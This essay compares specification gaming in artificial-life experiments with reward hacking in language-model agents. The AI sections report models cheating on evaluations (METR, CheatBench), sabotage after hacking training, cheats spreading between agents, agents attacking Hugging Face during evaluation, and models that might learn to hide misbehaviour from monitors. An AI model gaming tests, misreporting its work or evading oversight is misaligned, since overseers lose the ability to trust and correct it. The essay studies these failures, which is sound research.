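The founder of the poetic tradition had a name but no other traits. Language models can already write haiku, but it is surprising that about 28 generations kept writing poems, nearly 6,000 in all. Cognizant estimates that agents read them 127,000 times, or about 21 times per poem. It gives no comparable figure for other texts, so the total could reflect either the poems' popularity or how many there were.

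Cognizant says it planted a third example, a joke scripture about search rankings. Later agents expanded it, destroyed most of it and kept rules about honesty and consent. Those rules may have come from the language model more than from the agents' society, since developers often train models to be honest and considerate. *TerraLingua* links the agents' cooperative bias to such training. Cognizant could test this by planting the same scripture in 20 copies of the world and an unrelated text in another 20. If both sets developed similar ethics, the scripture would have had little influence on them.

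The paper's controlled experiments, with five runs in each of eight conditions, provide stronger evidence. When agents could write artefacts but not read them, the longest chain of artefacts that built on earlier ones averaged 51 links, compared with 175 in the standard world, and groups showed the least division of labour. This supports Cognizant's claim that some of the behaviour comes from interaction between agents, not just from the individual model.

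However, agents that couldn't read any artefacts still produced chains of 51. They may have passed ideas on through messages and their own memories. Another language model reconstructed the chains, and it may also have included connections that weren't there. Reading also showed no sign of helping populations survive, since those that couldn't read lasted longer on average (2,251 steps compared with 1,671).

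The prompt also had a large effect on how many artefacts the agents made. When the researchers removed its closing remarks about goals, the number fell from 5.31 per agent to 2.33. When they encouraged creativity instead, it rose to 9.62, but the agents neglected food and reproduction, and these populations lasted only 108 steps on average.

Misleading names are a worse problem in worlds where the creatures describe their own behaviour. An agent may write that it is moving "in support of the group's expansion efforts" when it is only going to get food. In *TerraLingua*, a language model reads the agents' logs and labels their behaviour with terms such as altruism and deception. The model checks its labels in a second pass, but the paper acknowledges that it can still misclassify events. Records of who gave energy to whom would be firmer evidence of altruism.

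Researchers could also replace words such as "energy", "steal" and "die" with meaningless codes while leaving the rules unchanged. Agents would then have to learn from experience what each action did. If they still robbed their neighbours when close to starving, the consequences of robbing in that world would help explain the behaviour, along with the stories in the training text.

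## When evolution satisfies the score but not the designer's aim

A behaviour can appear in every run and help the creatures that have it, but be useless to the person who set up the experiment. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory saw this when they evaluated GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolving them. They gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, and scored each evolved version by how many tests it passed. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

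This is specification gaming, which means satisfying an objective as written but not as its author intended. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the objective is a reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts the GenProg story along with many others that researchers had previously shared by word of mouth.

The collection doesn't show how often such cases occur, because its organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions as "greatest hits". Lehman and colleagues think badly chosen scores are probably the most common source of surprise in the field, an informed opinion that isn't based on a count. Journal articles may instead underreport these cases, because researchers tend to repair the score and publish only the final experiment.

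### When a score can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer what they describe as the first formal definition. It compares a proxy, which is the objective that the designer writes down, with the true objective, which is what the designer wants. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total that a policy can expect to earn. The pair is hackable if two of the available policies, A and B, satisfy

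J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

A proxy and a true objective form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. If no two policies do this, the pair is unhackable.

As an invented example, suppose a designer wants creatures that can travel, and scores them by their average speed over ten seconds. One creature crawls at 0.3 metres per second. Another is a rigid pole 8 metres tall that falls over and then lies still. The middle of the pole moves 4 metres sideways as it falls, so its average speed is 0.4 metres per second and it scores higher than the crawler.

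| Policy | Proxy: average speed over ten seconds | True objective: speed it can keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall over | 0.4 | 0 |

A pole of height h scores h ÷ 20, so it beats this crawler only if it is taller than 6 metres. But crawlers in early generations are slower. If the best one manages only 0.05 metres per second, any pole taller than 1 metre beats it, and poles may take over the population before good crawlers evolve.

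Whether a proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair depends on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, the pair is unhackable, because any improvement in the proxy gains the owner at least 1 and neglecting the kitchen loses them at most 1.

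This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. It scores 0.4 on the proxy, and its value to the owner is 1.4. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time, the proxy score rises to 0.5 and the value to the owner falls to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When every random policy is available, a pair of objectives is unhackable only if one gives all policies the same total or both rank them in the same order. With a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy outside these two cases. A creature whose network outputs probabilities can act at random much as the robot can, so almost any imperfect score for it is probably hackable.

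The definition of hackability is a poor guide to which scores creatures will game. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable pair of score and aim may never lead to hacking. A pair can also count as hackable because of a policy with a low score and enormous true value, even though a search for high scores is unlikely to find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

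*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a good definition of hacking should say what makes a proxy reasonable in the first place, and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The falling pole would count as hacking under such a definition, because speed is a sensible proxy for travelling and a creature that lies still after two or three seconds is below any level the designer would accept.

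### Creatures that fell over

The pole is a simplified version of a real case. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows animals made of jointed blocks that evolved to swim, walk, jump and compete. Sims's web page also mentions outtakes in which "unexpected methods of cheating were discovered".

Sims wanted the land creatures to walk or crawl, and measured their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that simply fell over. According to Lehman and colleagues, some added a somersault, which kept them moving for longer. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each body had settled as low as it would go, and only then measuring speed. After that, creatures evolved that shuffled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms.

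In 1994, Sims wrote only that it can be necessary to stop creatures from gaining speed by falling. The details about height and somersaults come from the 2018 collection, but he is one of its co-authors.

Peter Krcah's creatures show how fixing one loophole can open another. He wanted them to jump, so he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which raised some scores nearly tenfold.

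Sims had scored jumping by the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment. A tower would have scored nothing, since its base stays on the ground, and a toppling pole would have scored very little, since its top comes down as its bottom goes up. Krcah's second score failed because it tracked one particular block instead of checking whether the whole body had left the ground.

The collection includes several cases with other kinds of score:

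| Aim | Written measure | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a program | Match between its output and a target file | A program that deleted the target files | Change the score or ban the behaviour |
| Repair a program without long computations | Tests passed, with a limit on processor use | Programs that slept for ever | Change the score or ban the behaviour |
| Learn which foods are poisonous | Reward for eating food, punishment for eating poison | Networks that ate every second item, because food and poison alternated | Randomise the order |

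The deleted files are an odd case. Once one random program had deleted the targets, every program in the population received a perfect score, so selection could not have favoured that program over its competitors.

### Organisms that stopped copying under test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Avida organisms also evolve to copy themselves faster by completing tasks, which would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent it. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, placed the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. The system removed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

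Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment gave organisms the same inputs every time, while inputs in the main world varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs, which Lehman and colleagues describe as "playing dead". The system measured these organisms as slow and let them live, and in the main world they completed their tasks and copied quickly.

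Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main world's, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. Organisms now used the random inputs to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A mutant that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test, and so of surviving to benefit from it later. One that did the task 90% of the time would have passed only one test in ten. But the system tested only new mutants, so a lineage that passed once could keep its advantage until the next mutation.

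He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main world and removing any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because he was measuring the rate he wanted to hold constant directly in the main world, with no separate test for organisms to pass.

Ofria co-authored the collection, so the account is first-hand, but it does not include the number of runs or the code that responded to the inputs. A simple check would be to supply the test inputs in the main world, where the same organisms should also stop copying.

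The programs that Cicala and colleagues saw halt during testing used an input in much the same way, but the benefit was shorter running time, and the experimenters were not trying to suppress anything.

### Can creatures game a world without a score?

Organisms can evolve to get round a written test even in a world with no fitness function, where strictly they have no objective to game. Avida does not rank its organisms, but Ofria had added a rule that decided which mutants lived, and organisms evolved to evade it. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a behaviour exploits than whether the world as a whole has a score.

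Some creatures exploit a score or a test, satisfying it without doing what the designer meant it to measure. Sims's falling creatures and Ofria's organisms both did this.

Some simulated creatures exploit flaws in the physics or the energy rules. Sims's simulator at first calculated movement with Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. The resulting errors grow with speed, and some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts so rapidly that the errors drove them through the water. The version he published used a more accurate method that adjusts the time step to keep the estimated error small.

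Nick Cheney's soft robots evolved a more roundabout version. To save computation, his simulator used longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells:

1. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator gave them long time steps.
2. In one long step, the bottom of the body could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision.
3. The simulator corrected this by pushing the body upwards.
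4. The push supplied energy that the creature had not spent, and repeated pushes made it vibrate across the floor.

Cheney and his colleagues raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

Both experiments scored movement, but this kind of exploit can also evolve without a score. Under survival selection, a creature that gains energy from a calculation error can leave more offspring, just like one that finds more food. PolyWorld's offspring-eating strain similarly exploited the energy that newborns received for free.

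A rule in a simulated world is flawed only in the sense that the designer meant it to do something else, and the creatures evolve under it as they would under any other rule. Still, designers can often detect an energy leak without judging the creatures' behaviour, by comparing the energy that enters the world with the energy that leaves it, as Yaeger did in PolyWorld.

The remaining cases are surprising but don't violate the designer's aim. Dormancy and alarm calls usually fall in this group. Beckmann and colleagues supplied sleep instructions to find out whether organisms would evolve to use them, so they had no reason to prevent organisms from sleeping through the night. GenProg's sleeping programs also became inactive when activity was penalised, but this was gaming because their designers wanted working programs.

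Agents could game a score for alarm calls in the same way. If a designer rewarded them for the number of warnings they gave, they might evolve to call constantly, whether or not a predator was near. Reggia and colleagues did not score the calls themselves. They wanted to find out when calling evolves, so neither calling nor silence could defeat the purpose of their experiments.

### Expectations that nobody wrote down

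One objection is that this boundary is in the wrong place, because no designer writes down everything that matters. An evolved lens system in the collection beat the best known designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, physicists supplied a model of the forces between carbon atoms and asked for arrangements with low energy. The program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

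Nobody would defend the thick lens just because the specification allowed it. Lehman and colleagues point out that a solution may be so ridiculous that experts never think to exclude it. If this unstated knowledge is part of a specification, then a world without a score also has a specification, made up of everything the designer took for granted, which creatures can violate.

Evolution can defy designers' expectations and still meet their requirements. Antoine Cully and his colleagues evolved gaits for a six-legged robot, looking for the fastest one for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but in simulation it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which met the requirement they had set. Similarly, Ray expected to adjust Tierra for years before anything interesting evolved. Parasites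 and their hosts appeared the first time it ran without crashing, which surprised him, but he had no reason to prevent them.

A reasonable test is whether the designer would have ruled out the behaviour if someone had described it beforehand. This is hard to apply afterwards because people misremember what they expected. If the designer changed the rules in response, that is better evidence that they objected, but the objection may be little more than taste. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), Sims made pairs of creatures compete for control of a cube. Some grew very tall and won by falling onto it, so he made taller creatures start further away. These creatures did get control of the cube, but Sims considered the strategy inelegant.

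Whether a result counts as an exploit depends on the designer's aim, as two cases from the collection show. Laura Grabowski and her colleagues rewarded Avida organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One population evolved to count its steps and stop exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues list this as a legitimate solution, but the networks that ate every second item as an exploit. Both relied on a regularity that the experimenters had left in the task, and the step counter would presumably fail on a longer trail. The networks count as an exploit because their designers were studying learning, and the networks succeeded without learning which items were poisonous.

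Designers of a world without a score could avoid much of this argument by writing down in advance what counts as a failure. A rule such as "No lineage should gain energy except by eating plants" would be enough to classify most energy exploits as failures, without ruling out other unexpected behaviour.

### Good individuals, worse groups

Evolution can also miss the designer's aim without any exploit, when the score doesn't measure that aim. Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents* that groups of evolved agents got worse while the individuals they were copied from continued to do well. *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the work in detail.

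Each agent had six chemical sensors and evolved alone in a field with five patches of pheromone, a chemical that real ants use to mark trails. Its score was the amount of pheromone at its position, added up over 1,000 steps. Every ten generations, the researchers copied the best network into 1,024 agents and put them in a field without patches, where the agents left pheromone as they moved. The collective score was the average amount these agents collected, and it had no effect on selection.

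By generation 500 of one representative run, a lone agent went to the strongest point of a patch and stopped. Agents in a group gathered in stationary clusters, and their collective score peaked. After generation 1,000, the clusters grew slightly and began to move. The collective score fell back to about its level at generation 100, although lone agents did as well as before. Across ten runs, collective scores varied widely once individuals had become good at the task, so the decline may not be typical.

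Takata and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker coupling between the agents' sensors and their movements, which they measured by mutual information, the same statistic as speaker consistency. But their results seem to contradict this. In the representative run, coupling was lowest in generation 500, when the group did best. In later generations across the ten runs, weaker coupling tended to go with higher collective scores. The correlation between coupling and score averaged −0.41 and ranged from −0.91 to 0.03.

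Random drift, which the 2024 version also suggests, is easier to believe. Once lone agents had nearly perfect scores, many mutations made no difference to an agent on its own but could still change how 1,024 copies behaved together. Selection would not remove those mutations, just as it would not preserve an inherited evaluation that no longer affected behaviour. The 2026 abstract's conclusion that "incentives for individual variation worked against the collective interest" is misleading if drift was the cause, because the agents had no incentive either way.

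Even if the designers had wanted good groups all along, the decline would not meet the formal definition of hacking, which requires the proxy to rise as the true objective falls. Here the proxy stayed level. To test the drift explanation, the researchers could take the network from generation 500, add random mutations, keep only the versions that score equally well on their own, and test each in a group of 1,024. If most of those groups did worse than the original, drift alone could explain the decline.

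## What these cases say about trained AI systems

Ofria's organisms passed a test by not copying themselves while it ran. Large language models also sometimes pass tests without doing the intended task. Because the organisms' behaviour evolved and the models' behaviour came from training, lessons from one apply to the other only where evolution and training work alike.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, often as an agent that can open files and run programs, and learns from the reward it receives. For coding tasks, the reward often depends on whether the finished program passes tests.

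### The two processes compared

| | Artificial ecosystem | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a hand-written ancestor or random networks | a network that has learned from human text |
| What varies | genomes, through random mutation | the attempts that one network makes at a task |
| What succeeds | creatures that leave more offspring | attempts that earn more reward |
| How change happens | successful genomes become more common | an algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight |
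| What lasts | genes, but usually not what a creature learned | everything stored in the weights |

Feedback is much more direct in training than in evolution. A gene for alarm calls spreads only if callers end up with more offspring, and hunger, predators and luck all affect that number. A language model receives a reward for one particular attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights that made the attempt likely. This feedback can still be crude when an agent takes hundreds of steps and the reward is a single pass or fail, because the algorithm can't easily separate the steps that helped from those that didn't.

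Even so, a rewarded habit spreads in much the same way as a useful mutation. Suppose a model can approach a task by several methods, and uses one of them with probability p. If that method earns an average reward of r, a simple learning rule changes the probability to

p' = p × e^(ηr) ÷ M

Here η sets the size of each update, and M is the average of e^(ηr) over all the methods. The update equation has the same form as the equation for the spread of a mutation, with e^(ηr) in place of the number of offspring.

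Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts and works honestly on the rest. Cheating always passes the tests, and η is 0.1. If honest work passes only 20% of the time, the ratio of cheating to honest work grows by a factor of e^0.08 with each update, and the two are equally common after about 57 updates. If honest work passes 90% of the time, this takes about 460 updates. The pressure to cheat is therefore strongest on tasks the model cannot yet do. Real training is messier because the methods share weights, so a change to one affects the others.

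Training can't reinforce a method that the model never tries, just as selection can't favour a mutation that hasn't happened. But while the first Tierra parasite arose only after a bit flipped, a language model's training text already includes many descriptions of people cheating in exams, so the model may try similar methods without such an accident.

The experiments on gaming apply fairly well to trained AI systems. They involve a score, a better way to raise it than the intended one, and a process that makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and training has all three. Results that depend on hunger, death or competition for space apply poorly, since a language model does not have to gather energy to produce its next answer. The possible drift in Ackley and Littman's inherited evaluations also has no close counterpart, because mutations can alter those evaluations, whereas the reward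 for a language model normally comes from outside the network.

### How often current models cheat

The research organisation METR (2026) had trouble measuring the ability of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. How it scored those attempts made an enormous difference:

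| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it is not a neutral compromise. METR also found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

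*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure cheating. Each of its environments combines a difficult task, an expectation of honest work and a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, an agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, and a file in another folder contains the coordinates. Coming across a clue to the file does not count as cheating, but trying to read the file does.

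They tested nine agents in ten categories and gave each category equal weight. These are the rates for six of the agents, in per cent:

| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
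| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 40 | 93 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work episode and hardly ever at board games, so it would be misleading to treat its overall rate of 46% as a fixed property of the model.

It is also debatable whether every positive result is cheating. In the mathematics category, the agent has to prove an open conjecture independently, and cheats if it opens a planted archive that contains a claimed proof. A mathematician who found such an archive would normally read it. Phan and colleagues accept that the same act can be legitimate in another setting, and rely on the task's wording to make the expectation clear. But when they changed one sentence in a chess task to ask for a demonstration of chess ability instead of victory over the best available programs, cheating fell sharply. Some of the very high rates in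 mathematics may also come from agents misunderstanding the task.

But misunderstanding cannot explain all of the cheating. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. After the checker rejected seven of its designs in a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next action.

Ofria's organisms behaved well only under test conditions. By contrast, agents that wrote that they suspected a test of their honesty cheated at least as much as the other agents. However, an agent that recognised a test without mentioning it would count as unsuspecting.

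*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 ordinary tasks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last three rates are lower than in *CheatBench*, and the order of Grok and Gemini is reversed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns against pooling such rates, because they depend on the tasks, the software around the model and the rule for deciding what counts as cheating. But in both sets of tests, models differ widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

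Cheating to raise a score can also have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked, not stealing answer keys.

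### Does reinforcement learning cause it?

*EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models. The one trained with more reinforcement learning exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the other. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to this behaviour, but two models from one family aren't enough to establish how much.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding agents unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. The calculation above would predict more shortcuts on hard problems, because honest work rarely earns a reward there. But this pattern doesn't prove that the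 habit came from those training environments, since a model that had only read about programmers looking up solutions might also do so when stuck.

To settle the question, researchers have to observe the habit as it develops. They can't do this with the leading commercial models, whose training methods are secret. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore trains small open models in simple grid worlds, which are closer to the artificial ecosystems than any coding test is. In one world where the reward already measures safe behaviour, four language models came close to the estimated maximum without extra training. This baseline shows that the models can cope with such a world when the reward matches the aim.

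### What else a model learns when it cheats

Training on a flawed score can affect behaviour that has nothing to do with the score. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments with loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes and also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much broader misbehaviour.

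Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights:

1. They took 103 coding problems and made the tests incorrect, so that a correct solution would fail.
2. They told the model about ways to pass without solving the problem, and rewarded it for passing.
3. They tested it on unrelated scenarios. In one, it could frame a colleague for an offence in order to gain influence.

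The models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time, and their misalignment scores rose as they began to cheat. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. In another version, the researchers added a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not learned to.

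Giving a model advance permission to cheat did not reduce its misalignment. Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model repeated this view and defended it in debate, yet after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. There were only four or five runs of each kind, but the ranges do not overlap.

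It is less certain whether permission in the training prompt helps in general, because a separate replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. The setup also included hints about the cheats and made honest success impossible, so it demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common that mechanism is in ordinary training.

This result has no obvious parallel in artificial life. An Avida organism that stops copying itself when tested has no concept of deceit that could spread to the rest of its behaviour. A language model, however, has learned from text in which people who cheat often do other bad things. This association is the most likely reason why the misbehaviour spreads and why a change in the wording can stop it.

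Cheating can also pass from one agent to another by example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of one another's work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated while the record was empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Agents were then given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

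Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The 33% should be interpreted cautiously, because an agent could take the statement about visible tests as permission. This ambiguity doesn't affect the difference between 70% and 32%, which came from the agents' earlier experience. In Tierra a parasite spread by copying itself, but here a behaviour spread among agents that were already running, much as a habit spreads among people.

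### Inspection and retraining

Unlike natural selection, a designer can look for unwanted behaviour in training, change the reward and train again. How well this works depends on what the designer can observe.

Ray could follow a parasite's code instruction by instruction. Nobody can read billions of weights this way, but language models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can search it for signs of cheating. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was open enough to detect. It partly credited OpenAI for not training the model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning. Such training might only have taught the model to hide its intentions.

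METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's separate test selected for organisms that evaded it, until he measured copying in the main world instead. The nearest equivalent for language models is to monitor them during real work. But if developers then train models on what the monitor catches, they will again favour models whose misbehaviour it misses.

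A falling rate of misbehaviour is therefore hard to interpret. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. The company credits better training data and better grading during reinforcement learning. That may well be right, but OpenAI was measuring its own model. *CheatBench* provides some outside evidence that a model's good conduct can be uneven: Astra never cheated in software engineering but always did when it had to do tedious calculations by hand.

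Inspection can also miss serious problems. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment that severe. It has added tests for the behaviour and is fixing or removing training environments that encourage it. In a separate project, Anthropic used automated researchers to retrain models against ten known failures, and it considers the results promising. It had not tested whether the improvements would last through extended reinforcement learning on other tasks, when reward hacking would be most likely to return.

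### The right reward and the wrong goal

A correct reward does not guarantee the right behaviour either. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all, so the reward matched the aim exactly.

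During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent earned the same reward whether it had learned to go to the coin or to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end.

This is goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written reward by behaving in a way the designer did not want. The CoinRun agent scores badly on the written reward. That reward was already correct, so changing it would not have helped.

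More varied training does help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) tried another remedy, an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there, and reported that it pursued the correct goal. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one game and relies on access to the new levels, and a developer may not know in advance which conditions will change.

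Gui's coding agents fall between the two categories. If they learned to look for leaked answers because training had rewarded it, the original fault was reward hacking. But looking for an answer that isn't there earns no reward, so in the new environment the habit persists without the reward that created it. A developer would then have to both repair the old environments and retrain the model to drop the habit.

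### Is evolution evidence about AI?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that selecting a system for one objective can produce a system that pursues a different one. The standard example is human evolution. Selection favoured genes that left more copies, but people want food, friendship and sex, and many use contraception. By the same argument, developers who select AI systems for good results in training may get systems whose own goals only happened to produce those results.

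Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the two processes are too different for this inference. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it aligned with human aims stop working. People who predict it often point out that human abilities grew extremely fast once civilisation began, although our genes had hardly changed.

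Pope attributes this speed to the difference between learning and evolution. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly all of that learning disappeared when the animal died. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. He argues that AI developers can't get a similar speed-up, because training already puts almost all its computing power into one network and keeps the result.

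Pope makes a similar objection about goals. Evolution shaped the human brain's reward signals and ways of learning, and each person's values developed from those during life, so evolution never trained a brain to value the spread of its genes. Modern people also grew up in a different environment from their ancestors and learned different things there, so Pope compares them to a new training run rather than to an already trained system in new conditions. It would be very odd for an AI developer to recreate this, because they would have to build a learner whose internal objective left out human aims, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and never intervene.

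The creature with a taste for sweetness shows what he means. Its learning worked correctly when it switched to the harmful fruit, because that fruit was sweeter. The failure was in the inherited reward, which selection had tested only in a world of berries and roots.

Pope's argument is strong against using human evolution to predict how large or fast a failure in AI would be, but weaker against the claim that such a failure can happen at all. The CoinRun agent had no inherited reward and no separate lifetime of learning. Its designers trained its behaviour directly, with the correct reward, and it still learned the wrong goal. A system can therefore learn the wrong goal without the two levels, evolution and lifetime learning, that shaped humans. People who worry about misdirected goals can keep much of their conclusion without the analogy to evolution.

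On the other hand, spreading the coins slightly more widely was enough to fix that agent. Jose and Stastny also changed how a model generalised by adding a sentence to its training prompt. Developers can notice a problem and vary the conditions, which no one could do during human evolution. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to go wrong less often than the human example suggests, at least where developers can recognise the failure.

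One part of Pope's contrast has become less clear since he wrote. Language models can change their behaviour in response to what they read during a task, as Vaid's agents did when they copied cheats from a shared record. This is a kind of learning in an already trained system, and agents can pass on what they learn through the record. It still differs greatly from the case Pope describes, because the agents start with everything in their trained weights and do not have to relearn it.

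Artificial life could test the disputed mechanism more directly than human history can. An experimenter could use the world of berries and roots, let creatures sense how sweet each food is, and prepare three groups for it:

- In the first group, evolution sets fixed food preferences and the creatures do not learn.
- In the second, evolution sets only the reward, and each creature learns its preferences during life.
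- In the third, the experimenter trains a network directly, with energy gained as the reward, and then switches learning off.

The experimenter would then add the sweet but nearly worthless fruit and count how many creatures in each group starved. If the second group starved far more often than the third, and the gap grew when creatures had 10,000 meals in a lifetime instead of ten, Pope would be right that indirect selection causes much of the trouble. If the directly trained networks starved just as often, the more likely cause would be training in a world where sweetness and energy always went together.

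The experimenter could also let young creatures copy their elders' preferences, to see whether passing on learned preferences produced the sudden improvement that Pope describes. Human evolution happened once, and nobody can rerun it without culture to compare.

To estimate how often a language model will pursue the wrong goal, researchers have to vary the training of language models and test them in conditions the training did not include. They could not estimate this from the number of creatures that starved. The creatures have a few inputs and no knowledge of human life, whereas Jose and Stastny's results seem to depend on what the model had learned from human writing.
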